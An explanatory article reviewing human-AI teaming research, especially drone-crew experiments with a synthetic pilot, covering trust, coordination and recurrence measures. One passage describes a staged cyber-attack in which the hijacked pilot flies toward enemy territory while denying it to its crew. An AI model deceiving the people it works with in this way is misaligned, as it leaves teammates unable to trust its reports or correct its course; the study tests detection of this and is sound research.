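# How AI teammates affect trust, coordination and shared understanding in human teams

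## What an AI teammate is and how team cognition is measured

Human-AI teaming means adding an artificial agent to a group of people as a member. The term also covers the research on how this affects the group. The researchers come mostly from human factors (the study of how people work with machines), organizational psychology and computer science. Since the 2010s they have run experiments in which agents fly simulated aircraft, advise search-and-rescue crews, coach teams and join discussions. Some early agents followed hand-written rules. Others were played by a hidden person, a method called Wizard of Oz that lets researchers test abilities nobody has built yet. Recent agents are mostly language models.

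Researchers want to know whether the team does better with the agent, whether people trust it, and whether the members still understand the task the same way and get information to one another in time. A team can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another. An agent can be excellent at its own job and still make the team worse, for instance by withholding information that a teammate is waiting for.

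### Which agents count as teammates

A human-autonomy team is the strictest version of the AI teammate idea. Researchers commonly cite a definition from a review of 76 experiments by the psychologist Thomas O'Neill and colleagues. In *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research*, O'Neill describes such a team as having at least one human and one autonomous agent who depend on each other, each hold a distinct role that the others recognize, and pursue a common goal. The agent also needs some agency, meaning room to act on its own.

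Engineers have long graded machines by autonomy, meaning how much a machine decides and does without human approval. On the usual ten-level scale, a human does everything at level 1, and the computer only offers or narrows down options at levels 2 to 4. At level 5 it proposes an action and carries it out if a human approves, at level 6 it goes ahead unless a human vetoes the action in time, and from level 7 it acts without asking first. O'Neill and colleagues count a machine as a teammate from level 5 up.

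An autopilot meets part of this definition. The pilot depends on it, it has a distinct role, and it arguably shares the pilot's goal of keeping the plane level. But it fails the agency requirement, because it only holds the heading and altitude the pilot picks. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, compare it to an elevator that goes to the floor someone selects. They expect the same pilot to balk at a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of a trusted wingman, because the pilot must now believe that the machine will help when it matters. They also acknowledge that both the autopilot and the drone run on algorithms, so the distinction depends partly on how the human sees them.

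Suppose one member of a five-person team keeps a chatbot open in a browser tab. It answers only when that member types, the other four may not know it exists, and nobody else's work depends on it. By O'Neill's criteria, the chatbot is a tool, however good its answers are. The same model would start to qualify as a teammate if the team added it to their group chat, gave it the job of tracking who has agreed to do what, and let it speak up when two promises conflict.

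An AI agent that flies a drone crew's aircraft easily qualifies as a teammate. The navigator tells the pilot where to go, and the photographer needs to know the altitude and speed to set the camera. If the pilot is software, the two people cannot take a photograph without it, and it depends on them to find the target.

Researchers use the term much more loosely than this. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 53 experimental papers by team structure. In one paper, a person and an AI check faces at the door of a restricted building; in another, two people and an AI photograph targets from the air. Thirty-four of the papers paired one human with one AI, and in 18 studies the human's job was to accept or reject the AI's recommendation. Hughes and Habli found five main types of team, plus eight studies whose structure matched no other, and they doubt that findings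 carry over from one type to another. That doubt seems right, since trust in an AI that labels photographs may have little to do with trust in one that flies a plane. *AI teammate* is therefore best used as a broad term for any artificial agent presented to people as a member of their team, whether it has its own role or only advises.

### The case against the word "teammate"

Some computer scientists would rather not call AI a teammate. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, asked designers to stop portraying machines as intelligent autonomous teammates and to describe them as powerful appliances and remotely operated devices. Part of the argument is that a device can be highly automated and still leave a person in control, as a digital camera does. Shneiderman (2021), in *Human-Centered AI*, also argued that only humans are legally and morally liable. In robotic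 surgery, for example, the surgeon performs the operation by guiding the instruments from a console.

The psychologist Clifford Nass showed in many experiments that people respond socially to computers built to seem human. *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from Shneiderman's 2022 book, calls it a fallacy to conclude from this that designers should build humanlike machines. The experiments did not test whether something that looked and acted nothing like a person would have worked better.

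The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), written by an expert committee in the United States, gives the fullest reply. It argues that "teammate" implies neither humanness nor equal rank. People and animals make good teams, for example, even though the animals are not in command. Who controls whom depends on the mission, so a team can include an AI and keep a human in charge. Like Shneiderman, the committee dislikes humanlike features, which it considers misleading. It favors the word "teammate" because it wants AI designers to draw on three decades of research on how teams work, most of which they ignore.

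*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) extends the dog comparison but concedes that military AI systems are not agents, at least not yet. It argues that their handlers should still treat them as partners, because it is risky to use an opaque and unpredictable system as one would use a hammer. *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* (2025) instead considers the tool language outdated and describes current systems as active collaborators that learn and make independent decisions. *Beyond the tool vs. teammate debate* offers the "sidekick" as a compromise.

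The two main camps are closer on design than their vocabulary suggests. Both want humans in control and distrust machines that pretend to be people. The committee's reply does not settle who is to blame when an AI teammate fails, but it does not need to claim that the AI is. It is still an open question whether treating a machine as a teammate changes what people do, though there is some evidence that it can. In a 1996 experiment by Nass and colleagues, participants who were made interdependent with a computer rated its information as better and conformed to it more than other participants did. Feeling part of a team with a computer is therefore useful when the computer is right but makes things worse when it is wrong.

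### Two places to look for team cognition

Team cognition is the knowledge and interaction through which a team perceives, decides and acts together. Researchers disagree about where it is.

The older account of team cognition locates it in people's minds. A mental model is a person's understanding of how something works and what it will do next, and a shared mental model is the overlap between members' understandings of the task, the tools and one another. The idea came from watching expert teams, who often coordinate without speaking. A related concept is transactive memory, a team's shared sense of who knows what. It depends on members knowing different things as well as on what they know in common. For example, only one person needs to understand the camera, as long as everyone knows who that is.

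*The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) pooled 65 studies of team cognition. Teams with better team cognition performed better, and the link held after the researchers accounted for the teams' behavior and motivation. These are correlations, and working well together probably builds shared understanding as much as shared understanding helps teams work well. Still, the findings are a solid reason to care about how an agent affects shared understanding.

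The rival account is interactive team cognition. According to *Team Cognition as Interaction*, team cognition is an activity that takes place in the interactions among members, so researchers have to measure it at the level of the whole team and can't capture it by adding up what each person knows.

Suppose a navigator, a pilot and a photographer have photographed twelve targets. A researcher from the first camp privately asks each the same ten questions, such as who decides the altitude and what the photographer needs to know before each target. The navigator and the photographer give the same answer to eight questions, so their similarity is 80 percent. Six of those shared answers are correct, so their shared accuracy is 60 percent. The distinction matters because two people can agree on every answer and both be wrong. More elaborate surveys ask members how closely pairs of concepts, such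 as altitude and camera setting, are related and compare the patterns in their answers.

A researcher from the second camp reads the message log instead of asking the questions. At the first target, the pilot sends the photographer the altitude before anyone asks, which is called *pushing* information. At the second, the photographer waits, then asks, and gets an answer fifteen seconds later, which is called *pulling* it. Over twelve targets, the researcher can count the pushes and pulls and time the delays. These directly measure coordination, which is whether the right information or action reaches the right member in the right order and on time.

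The order of messages is also informative. Suppose a log records messages from the navigator (N), the pilot (P) and the photographer (C, for camera). The log N-P-C-N-P-C-N-P-C repeats one routine. In N-P-C-C-P-N-N-C-N, the same three people speak, but no two-message sequence repeats. *Determinism*, the share of repeated communication patterns that form continuous sequences, is 100 percent in the first log and zero in the second. High values mean rigid, predictable communication. A team probably benefits from some routine and some ability to depart from it.

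The two methods can give opposite results for the same crew. Everyone might know that the photographer needs the altitude, and the pilot might still send it late every time. This delay wouldn't show up in the survey. It would show up in the log, but the log wouldn't explain why the pilot was late.

The survey has a further problem when the pilot is software. A rule-based agent has no opinions to report, and a language model's answers may not match how it acts. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, address this by distinguishing human mental models, the representations a machine maintains, and whether the actions of the two fit together. They also cite a 2024 finding that language models writing dialogue produce fewer of the small checks and acknowledgments people use to establish that they have understood each other, so fluent messages are weak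 evidence of a shared understanding.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when they are uncertain and vulnerable. Researchers usually measure it with rating scales, which capture *stated* trust. *Reliance* is behavior, such as taking the agent's advice, handing it a task or no longer checking its work.

A trust questionnaire cannot replace a record of what people did. Lyons and colleagues describe an experiment in which software proposed new routes for a drone. When participants could see why it suggested a change, they complied twice as often, and an earlier correlation between trust and compliance disappeared. Plausibly, people who can judge the reason for a suggestion no longer need to rely on their general opinion of the machine.

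Trust calibration is how well a person's trust in an agent matches what the agent can do. If an agent is right in seven cases out of ten, a person who accepts all ten suggestions trusts it too much. But someone who accepts exactly seven may be no better off if those seven include all three mistakes. Good calibration in practice means knowing when the agent is likely to be wrong, which an average trust score doesn't measure.

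### Who or what sets the timing

An intervention is a message or action by which an agent enters a team's work. A spoken intervention is also called an interjection. Designers can set the timing of interventions in three ways. The agent can follow a fixed schedule, such as speaking at minute ten whatever the team is doing. It can respond to an event it detects, as when software takes over a task because an operator's physiological signals suggest overload. Or it can wait for a human request. An agent that speaks or acts unasked is *proactive*, and one that waits for a request is *reactive*. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) reports that in nearly half of the literature on AI teammates, the user always starts the interaction.

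What prompts an agent to speak affects what an experiment can prove. On a fixed schedule, every team hears from the agent at the same moments, which makes teams easier to compare, but some messages come at bad times. An agent that responds to trouble will speak most to struggling teams, so researchers using a naive analysis could wrongly conclude that its help does harm. A similar problem arises when the agent speaks only on request, because teams that ask for help differ from teams that don't. To isolate the effect of timing, researchers have to vary when a message arrives without changing its content, as a few have done.

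### What 76 studies measured

Of the 76 experiments that O'Neill and colleagues reviewed, 70 measured performance. The next most common measures were workload (39), trust (24) and situation awareness (23), which means knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Only 15 experiments measured coordination, and six measured shared mental models.

This literature shows fairly well whether a team with an agent scores higher or lower, but it does not explain why very well. Teams with an agent tended to do worse than all-human teams. Poor communication is an obvious possible explanation, but no study in the review formally tested whether agents affected performance by changing communication. O'Neill adds that researchers almost never tracked how their measures changed over time, although trust and coordination clearly can change.

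An even bigger limitation is that only 22 of the 76 studies had two or more humans in the team. Most of the others had only one, so they could not test how an agent affects understanding between people. All the experiments took place in laboratories, with newly formed teams and little at stake. The search for studies also ended in 2020, before language models were good enough to join a team.

Higher autonomy generally went with better outcomes, but in 11 of the 15 studies that varied autonomy, the more autonomous agent also did more of the work, which would likely improve outcomes by itself. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (2026), a more recent review, finds no uniform benefit or harm from autonomy. The outcome depends on how people and machine share control, how smoothly responsibility passes between them, and whether the humans can still follow what is going on.

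## A synthetic pilot in a three-person drone crew

The navigator, pilot and photographer in the examples above come from a series of experiments in Nancy Cooke's laboratory, which has studied teamwork since 1997 by having people operate a simulated drone together. In the 2010s the laboratory first pretended to replace the human pilot with a synthetic one, and later actually did so. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) gives the fullest account of both experiments. Unlike most teams in this research, these crews had at least two humans, who had to deal with each other as well as with the pilot. A log recorded every message.

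### How a crew photographs a target

The simulator imitates parts of operating a Predator, a US Air Force reconnaissance drone. A mission lasts up to 40 minutes and usually has 11 or 12 targets on the ground, and the crew tries to get a good photograph of each. The navigator plans the route and knows the restrictions that apply at each point along it. The pilot controls heading, altitude and airspeed. The photographer adjusts the camera and takes the picture. They can't see one another's screens, and they communicate only by typed messages.

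Each target requires three exchanges in a fixed order, which the researchers call information, negotiation and feedback. The navigator tells the pilot the target's name, the size of the area around it and any limits on altitude and speed. The pilot and photographer then agree on an altitude and speed that suit the camera. Finally, the photographer tells the other two whether the picture is good. If the navigator is late, the pilot doesn't know where to fly. If the photographer forgets the feedback, the drone may linger over a target the crew has already finished. The timing is flexible, since a navigator can describe the next target early or at the last moment.

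A crew's mission score reflects how much it got done. Each crew starts a mission with 1,000 points and loses points for time spent in warning or alarm states, for missed targets and, above all, for a low rate of good photographs. Most crews in these experiments kept only a few hundred. The researchers also calculated *target processing efficiency*, which reflects how smoothly a crew handled each target. It starts at 1,000 and drops by one point for every second inside the target area and by 200 for a missed or bad photograph.

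The experimenters also set up roadblocks, such as a new target that appears mid-mission. They measured a crew's team situation awareness by the share of roadblocks it overcame. *Team Coordination of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2019) defines team situation awareness as getting the right information from the right person in time to deal with something unexpected.

### When people only think the pilot is software

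The first experiment tested how believing that the pilot was synthetic affected a crew. Cooke's team put 60 people into 20 crews of strangers, and each crew flew five missions in one day. The pilot was always an ordinary participant in a separate room. In 10 crews, the researchers told the navigator and photographer that the pilot was a person at another site. In the other 10, they said that the pilot was a computer. Since all the pilots were human novices, any consistent difference between the groups should come from what their teammates believed.

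The belief made no difference to the mission score, which averaged around 259 in the crews with an acknowledged human and 256 in the others. Experimenters who rated the teamwork at each target saw no difference either. Members' answers to a survey of their mental models were about as similar, and about as accurate, in both groups.

People did treat the supposed computer somewhat differently. Crews that believed in it exchanged 696 suggestions over the experiment, against 511 in the other crews, and nearly all of these came from the navigator or the photographer. Cooke and colleagues infer that people feel a need to control automation. The evidence for this is thin. The overall difference in suggestions was not statistically significant, and the claim relies on a difference in how the two groups changed across missions, with a p-value of .108. (A p-value is the probability of a difference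 at least this large if the label had no effect, and researchers usually want it below .05.)

The results for attitudes were stronger. Navigators and photographers who thought the pilot was a computer rated it a better team member, and were keener to work with it again, than those who knew it was a person. By the last mission, crews with the supposed computer pilot also reported a lower workload on a standard questionnaire about mental demand, effort and similar burdens. Low expectations could explain the ratings, because answering typed questions in ordinary English is unremarkable for a novice human pilot but would have been very impressive for software in the early 2010s.

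Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2018), in *The Impact of Perceived Autonomous Agents on Dynamic Team Behaviors*, drew a more negative conclusion from the same experiment. They report that crews who knew their pilot was human performed better and planned more, and they argue that merely believing the pilot was synthetic made it harder to plan and to anticipate teammates' needs. The better performance was in target processing efficiency, which the 2016 report left out for this experiment, so it doesn't contradict the equal mission scores. The planning result is harder to reconcile with the 2016 report, which also counted planning messages and found no significant difference. Demir and colleagues also recommend that people gain experience with synthetic agents to overcome negative perceptions, but this fits poorly with the finding that participants liked the supposed agent more.

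It is also unclear how many participants believed the story. At the end, the researchers asked navigators and photographers in the "synthetic" crews whether they had ever suspected that the pilot was human, and 90 percent said yes. The question hinted that the pilot was human, so the share who had suspected it was probably lower. But fluent chat was also a clue at the time, and an experiment whose participants only half believe the label probably understates the effect of full belief.

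### Replacing the pilot with a cognitive model

For the second experiment, the Air Force Research Laboratory supplied a real software pilot. Its developers built it in ACT-R, a *cognitive architecture*, or framework for writing programs that imitate human thought, including its limits. In ACT-R, a central set of if-then rules draws on separate modules for vision, movement, memory and current intentions. The pilot had about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. It read the chat, kept track of the situation, composed messages and flew the aircraft.

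The synthetic pilot could misunderstand messages that weren't written carefully. For example, it would probably fail to recognize a place called H-area if someone typed "haere," because the misspelling looked too much like "here." The researchers therefore gave the navigator and photographer written instructions with sample messages, and told them to use full sentences, avoid abbreviations and spell correctly. They also asked the navigator to put everything about a waypoint into one message, because if a request from the photographer arrived between two partial messages, the pilot might apply it to the wrong place.

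Thirty crews took part, with 10 in each of three conditions. The pilot was the ACT-R agent in one, a novice human in another and an experimenter in the third. The experimenter knew the task well and followed a script for exchanging the right information with teammates at the right time. The navigators and photographers were novices in all three conditions. The table gives the average scores that Cooke and colleagues report.

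| Measure | ACT-R agent | Novice human | Trained experimenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Target processing efficiency | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Teamwork rating (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |

Crews with the experimenter did best on every measure. Crews with the agent had a higher average mission score than crews with a novice pilot, but the difference was not significant. They were significantly less efficient at processing targets, and the agent's own flying score was much lower than the novice pilots'. In *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018) likewise report that the agent's crews matched all-human novice crews over a whole mission but processed targets less efficiently.

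Even the tie on mission scores slightly overstates the agent's performance. In four missions it stopped interacting with its teammates, although they had sent well-formed messages on time. The researchers attributed this to technical problems, treated the scores from those missions as missing and estimated them statistically. That is reasonable for comparing how the crews worked when the software ran, but someone deciding whether to fly with this pilot would want to count the breakdowns.

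In 120 earlier test runs with simple software partners, the agent averaged 889 points, above the average for human pilots. With human partners it averaged 608, and its scores varied about three times as much as the novices' did. It also got worse over the first four missions, while the novices improved. This may be because the humans drifted away from the recommended message format as the day went on, but that is a guess. The drop from 889 to 608 is the best evidence in the experiment that testing an agent on its own job, or with other software, can poorly predict how it will do in a human team.

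The ranking was similar for roadblocks. Crews with the experimenter had about four times the odds of overcoming a roadblock that novice crews had, and about seven times the odds that crews with the agent had. Crews with the agent overcame slightly fewer roadblocks than novice crews, but the difference was not significant. The two weaker groups also met fewer roadblocks, because each one appeared only when the drone reached a certain point in the mission.

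Cooke's team reported no workload results for this experiment. The lower workload in the first experiment was among crews working with a fluent human they took for a computer, so it doesn't show that the real agent made anyone's job easier. Having to write to the agent in complete, correctly spelled sentences may well have made the job harder.

### Less pushing, but not more pulling

The messages help explain why the agent's crews were slow at targets. Two experimenters tagged the chat for certain behaviors, including status updates, in which a member tells others something like the current altitude, usually without being asked. The agent's crews averaged 14.9 status updates, the novice crews 19.3 and the experimenter's crews 25.5. The agent's crews also repeated requests more often, averaging 0.71, compared with 0.47 for the novice crews and 0.41 for the experimenter's crews.

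In novice crews, inquiries about a teammate's status fell from 14.2 in the first mission to 7.4 in the last. In the experimenter's crews, they fell from 17.9 to about 12.7. Both declines are as one would expect if members were learning what the others needed and sending it before being asked. In the agent's crews, inquiries began at 5.5 and ended at 5.8.

The agent's crews made more status updates than inquiries, and fewer inquiries than either of the other groups. These counts don't really fit Cooke and colleagues' description, repeated in later papers, that the agent's crews pulled information more than they pushed it. It is more accurate to say that they pulled and pushed less information than the other groups, had to repeat themselves more, and never made the shift from asking to telling.

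Pushing information (volunteering it) was more strongly associated with good performance than pulling it (asking for it), both in all-human crews and in crews with the agent. But the best crews also asked the most questions. The experimenter's script included some of these questions to prompt the crew to share information before a target. A well-timed question can teach a team to push. If the pilot asks the photographer about altitude before three targets in a row, the photographer may volunteer it before the fourth. A designer who simply stopped an agent from asking questions would therefore probably make the crew worse.

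### Turning a chat log into a measure of rigidity

Message counts don't show how communication is spread over time. A crew could send 20 updates in a steady routine or in one burst after a long silence. To capture this pattern, the researchers used recurrence analysis, which looks for moments when a system returns to an earlier state. *Using recurrence analysis to examine group dynamics*, by Knight, Kennedy and McComb, introduces the method for research on groups.

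The analysis first divides a mission into minutes. Each member gets a 1 for every minute in which they sent at least one message and a 0 for every other minute, so a 40-minute mission becomes three rows of 40 digits. Here is an invented seven-minute mission.

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pilot | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
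| Photographer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The next step is to compare every minute with every later minute and mark the pairs in which each member has the same digit in both minutes. Minutes 1, 4 and 6 match one another, because only the navigator wrote. Minutes 2 and 5 match, because the pilot and photographer both wrote. Minutes 3 and 7 match, because nobody wrote. That makes five matching pairs: 1–4, 1–6, 4–6, 2–5 and 3–7.

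A square grid with the minutes along both sides can show each matching pair as a dot. Two dots that touch diagonally form a line, which means that a sequence has repeated. The pairs 1–4 and 2–5 form such a line because minutes 4 and 5 repeat minutes 1 and 2 in the same order. The other three dots stand alone. Every minute matches itself, so the analysis ignores the long diagonal that these matches form and counts only the dots on one side of it.

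Determinism, or DET, is the share of dots that belong to diagonal lines of at least some minimum length:

DET = Σ(l ≥ l_min) l·P(l) / Σ(all l) l·P(l)

*l* is the length of a line, P(l) is the number of lines with that length, and l_min is the length of the shortest line that counts as a repeated sequence. The example has one line of length 2 and three isolated dots, which count as lines of length 1. With l_min set at 2, the numerator is 2 × 1 = 2, the denominator is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5, and DET is 40 percent.

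Suppose instead that the crew stops writing after minute 2. The five silent minutes all match, which gives 10 dots. They form diagonal lines of length 4, 3 and 2, plus a single dot, so DET is 9/10, or 90 percent. Silence would therefore make the crew look highly organized.

This problem affects the real data. The researchers published plots for individual crews as illustrations. In two crews that performed well in the first experiment, determinism (DET) was 46 percent for the crew that knew its pilot was human and 77.6 percent for the crew that thought its pilot was synthetic. In the second experiment, it was 52 percent for a crew with the agent, 34 percent for a novice crew and 47 percent for a crew with the experimenter. The high determinism in the agent's crew came partly from minutes in which all three members were silent.

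Each of these figures describes one crew in one mission, not the average for its condition. The gap in the first pair may not reflect a difference between the two groups. When Cooke and colleagues applied recurrence analysis to the order of senders and receivers in all 20 crews, the groups did not differ significantly in determinism (p = .230). No single value marks a crew as rigid, since the crew at 77.6 percent did well, and in the second experiment only five points separated the supposedly rigid crew from the supposedly well-balanced one.

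Coding by the minute also discards a lot of information. If all three members write within the same minute, the analysis can't show whether they followed the required order or talked past one another. The researchers chose one-minute windows because determinism, on average, stopped rising at about that length. That is a sensible rule, but the score still depends partly on the window length.

### How one pilot made a whole crew rigid

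*Team coordination and effectiveness in human autonomy teaming* (2019) found that, across all 30 crews in the second experiment, coordination was rigid with the agent, unstable with a novice and *metastable* with the experimenter. In metastable coordination, patterns form and hold for a while but can still give way when the situation changes. The humans in the agent's crews were as inexperienced as those in the others, and they supplied two of the three rows of digits in every recurrence analysis, so much of the rigidity has to appear in the people's messages.

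The most likely cause is that the agent could track what it needed for its own job but understood very little about anyone else's. Suppose the photographer needs an altitude above 3,000 feet at the next target, as at the last two. A human pilot may start climbing early and say so. The agent needed a request each time, so the photographer had to notice the problem, write a full sentence and wait, while the navigator had little to do until the picture was taken. The humans had no reason to develop shortcuts, because the agent couldn't have followed them.

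The researchers call this effect *entrainment*, meaning that one member's way of communicating changes how the others communicate over time. The experimenter's crews are an example of it helping a team. Cooke and colleagues believe that the experimenter implicitly trained the other two by offering and requesting information at good moments, and they suggest that a sufficiently expert agent could do the same in team training. Those crews did improve across missions. Their high number of status updates is weaker evidence, because the experimenter probably wrote many of them. A proper test of entrainment would count only the navigator's and photographer's messages, and ideally check whether their habits persist with a different pilot.

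The written instructions could also explain the rigidity. Only the agent's crews had to write by template, while people in the novice crews could write however they liked. Packing everything into one long message produces fewer messages and more silent minutes, and that alone could raise determinism. A control group with a human pilot and the same instructions would have shown how much of the effect came from the agent's failure to anticipate. *Exploration of Teammate Trust and Interaction Dynamics in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Demir, McNeese and colleagues, 2021) reports the lab's third drone experiment, in which a hidden human played the agent with a restricted vocabulary and participants had similar cheat sheets. But all 22 crews worked under those conditions, so the experiment can't provide that comparison.

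### Is moderate stability best?

This work's most ambitious claim is that teams perform best when their coordination is moderately stable. Demir, Cooke and Amazeen (2018), in *A conceptual model of team dynamical behaviors and performance in human-autonomy teaming*, describe an inverted U, with poor performance when coordination is very stable or very unstable. They expect crews to move toward moderate stability as people gain experience and agents become more flexible.

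The idea is plausible, because a crew needs some routine to avoid working out each target from scratch, but will struggle with a new target halfway through if routine is all it has. The second experiment is weak evidence for it, though, because the crews with intermediate stability were also the ones with an expert pilot. That pilot was the experimenter, who had more practice, understood all three roles and had a script designed to produce good coordination. Any of these advantages would raise performance even if stability had no effect.

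Fitting a curve to all 30 crews doesn't remove the problem. If the expert's crews fall in the middle on stability and at the top on performance, the curve will bend downward on both sides whatever the reason for their success. A better test would compare crews within each condition, for example by checking whether moderately stable novice crews beat other novice crews. With 10 crews per condition, though, the existing data could probably detect only a large effect. Better still, researchers could give equally skilled pilots either strict or loose scripts.

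An earlier experiment from the same project gives some reason for doubt. Before introducing the agent, Cooke's team compared 10 crews that talked over an intercom with 10 that typed, because software could handle text better than speech. Recipients took an average of 10.5 seconds to open a typed message. Coordination was significantly more stable in the typing crews, though the measure of stability was not determinism. Their mission scores were somewhat lower, but the difference was not significant. Typing instead of talking can thus make a crew's coordination more stable without any agent and without a clear effect on performance.

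It is also unclear whether patterns in message timing count as team cognition. In *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, Josten (2026) reviews 51 publications and rejects the frequency of communication as evidence of team cognition. Josten requires evidence that a message carried information relevant to the task, that someone took it up, and that it changed the team's understanding or coordination. Message timing recorded as ones and zeros can't meet that standard. The coordination scores in the drone studies come closer because they time particular exchanges about each target, but in the first experiment they did not differ significantly between the groups either.

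None of the closest follow-ups is a replication. The inverted-U paper combined the drone crews with a second study, but its teams were pairs of humans searching for victims in the video game Minecraft. The third drone experiment had no all-human or novice-pilot group. *Prospects for Augmenting Team Interactions* (2022) reported that suitable measures of coordination, and methods for detecting changes in it, had not yet been widely investigated.

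*When robots reshape teams* describes a design that would help separate the effect of what an agent does from the effect of what people think it is. Two participants search for victims with the help of a navigator, which is a person in one condition and a robot secretly controlled by an experimenter in the other. Both navigators use the same prompts and speak only when asked for suggestions, so a difference between the conditions could not come from better advice or timing. However, the design can't measure the value of anticipation, because neither navigator offers anything unasked.

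The ACT-R pilot predates language models, and a current model would avoid some of its failures. It would have no trouble with "haere" or a string of abbreviations, so a crew could drop the message templates and would probably repeat itself less. But the delay at each target would remain if the model wrote only when a teammate addressed it, because the photographer would still have to ask for the altitude every time.

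## Failures, cyber-attack and trust in the drone crew

The ACT-R pilot had sometimes failed by accident, but in the lab's third drone experiment the researchers caused failures deliberately to see how crews recovered and how their trust changed. *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, by McNeese, Demir and colleagues, describes 22 crews, each with two participants as navigator and photographer. A trained experimenter secretly played the software pilot, using the ACT-R agent's limited vocabulary. Each crew flew four 40-minute missions in one session and six more in another, one or two weeks later.

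Using a hidden person let the researchers control the failures. They could make the pilot misunderstand a message at the same target for every crew, which is hard to arrange with real software.

### Three kinds of failure

Every mission after the first had one equipment failure, which the researchers call an automation failure, and one pilot failure, which they call an autonomy failure. In an equipment failure, information on the pilot's or photographer's display, such as the distance to the target, was wrong or missing. A teammate with a working display had to send the right numbers, and the crew had 400 seconds to get a good photograph. In a pilot failure, the pilot misunderstood a message or lost track of what the crew was doing, and the humans had to keep sending the correct information until the pilot acted on it.

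The cyber-attack came once, in the last ten minutes of the tenth mission. The hijacked pilot flew toward enemy territory while denying it. To overcome the attack, the navigator or photographer had to notice the wrong course and report it to an intelligence officer by chat. During training, the experimenters had shown the navigator the enemy waypoint and said the crew should raise the alarm if the drone headed for it.

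### What crews learned to overcome

Crews overcame about 65 percent of equipment failures and about 64 percent of pilot failures, but only 41 percent of crews overcame the cyber-attack. As the missions went on, crews overcame more of the equipment failures but fewer of the pilot failures, even though their scores and their efficiency at targets improved.

The crews also pushed more information and pulled less over the ten missions. Crews with the real ACT-R agent never made this shift. The most likely reason for the difference is that the hidden experimenter sent and requested information on time, despite the limited vocabulary. More pushing would also help with equipment failures, because a photographer who already receives the altitude from a teammate loses little when the display goes wrong. It would help less when the pilot ignores what people send.

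The order of the failures could also explain the trends. The researchers decided in advance which failure would occur in which mission, so if the harder pilot failures came late, crews would seem to get worse at handling them. Crews in a later experiment with a similar setup did get worse at handling equipment failures between the second and fourth missions, apparently because the failures became more complex.

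The attack happened only once, so crews had no chance to learn from it. It also came in the mission with the most targets, at the end of a long day, so the low success rate may not be due to the attack alone. Crews may also have learned over nine earlier missions to resend the correct waypoint, which is the right response to a confused pilot but wastes time if the pilot is hijacked.

### Was the better crew more rigid?

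The researchers also looked closely at two crews in the tenth mission, one that overcame all three failures and one that overcame only the equipment failure. In a 2019 summary of the lab's drone experiments, they report determinism, which is higher when communication is more rigid, as 48 percent for the better crew and 54 percent for the worse one. But they also describe the better crew as more rigid, so the numbers and the description can't both be right.

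The original papers don't settle which is wrong. *The Complex Dynamics of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2018), where the comparison first appeared, describes the better crew as more flexible, which fits the numbers and suggests that "rigid" was a slip. But in 2021, Demir and colleagues described what seem to be the same two crews and gave 56 percent for the better one and 51 percent for the worse, which fits "rigid." They also reported that the better crew's longest repeated sequence was shorter, four minutes against six, and took this to mean that its communication was less stable.

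This comparison is best ignored because it involves only two crews and a gap of five or six points that changes direction from one paper to another. The clearer difference is that the better crew talked more during every failure. In the worse crew, the navigator took no part during the pilot failure, and the photographer may not have noticed the attack.

Demir and colleagues also analyzed all 22 crews, which is more informative. Crews with more predictable communication recovered from more pilot failures. That makes sense, since repeating a correction until the pilot obeys is a predictable pattern. For equipment failures, crews with a middling level of determinism did best. This gives some support to the inverted U. Every crew here had the same kind of pilot, which avoids a problem with the second experiment, where the crews in the middle also had the expert pilot.

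The support is modest, though. The model for equipment failures explained only 11 percent of the variation in recovery. Twenty-two crews in two sessions also give only 44 recovery rates, but the analysis has 88 observations. It apparently counts each crew's result twice, once for each participant, which would make the finding look more certain than it is.

### Trust in the pilot fell

Participants filled in a 25-question trust survey after the fourth and tenth missions. Trust in the pilot fell from 4.09 to 3.54 on a five-point scale. McNeese and colleagues call this significant, although their main analysis gives p = .051 for the overall change between sessions. They also define 5 as "strongly disagree" in one place and "strongly agree" in another. If 5 means "strongly disagree", the lower score would indicate more trust.

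A fall in trust is still the more plausible reading. Bhatti, Demir and colleagues studied 30 other crews in *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate* and also found that trust in the pilot fell once failures began, while trust between the two humans rose. Their abstract says people pushed less information to the pilot, but their detailed results show the navigator pushing more to it, so people apparently don't always share less with a teammate they trust less.

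McNeese and colleagues also sorted the 22 crews by performance, leaving out two that scored well but overcame few failures. They conclude that low-performing crews trusted the pilot less than medium- and high-performing crews did, but the evidence is weak. Among the questions about the pilot, the groups differed significantly only on whether participants would tell it about their own mistakes. The average was 3.31 in low-performing crews, 4.35 in medium ones and 3.79 in high ones, and only the gap between low and medium was significant. With 25 questions and three groups to compare, one such gap could easily be due to chance. The fall in trust over time did not differ significantly between the groups either.

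The other five questions that separated the groups were about the human teammate. For example, people in low-performing crews more strongly wanted a way to monitor their human partner (4.00, against 2.50 in high-performing crews). In this experiment, performance was therefore more closely tied to how the two humans saw each other than to how they saw the pilot.

### Training people to work with a faulty pilot

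*The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a little training could prepare crews for failures. It studied the same 30 crews as Bhatti's team. Each crew received a slideshow and a practice mission, then flew five missions in one day, again with a hidden experimenter as the pilot. The first mission had no failures, and each of the others had two. Ten crews got ordinary training, and the other 20 got one of two special versions.

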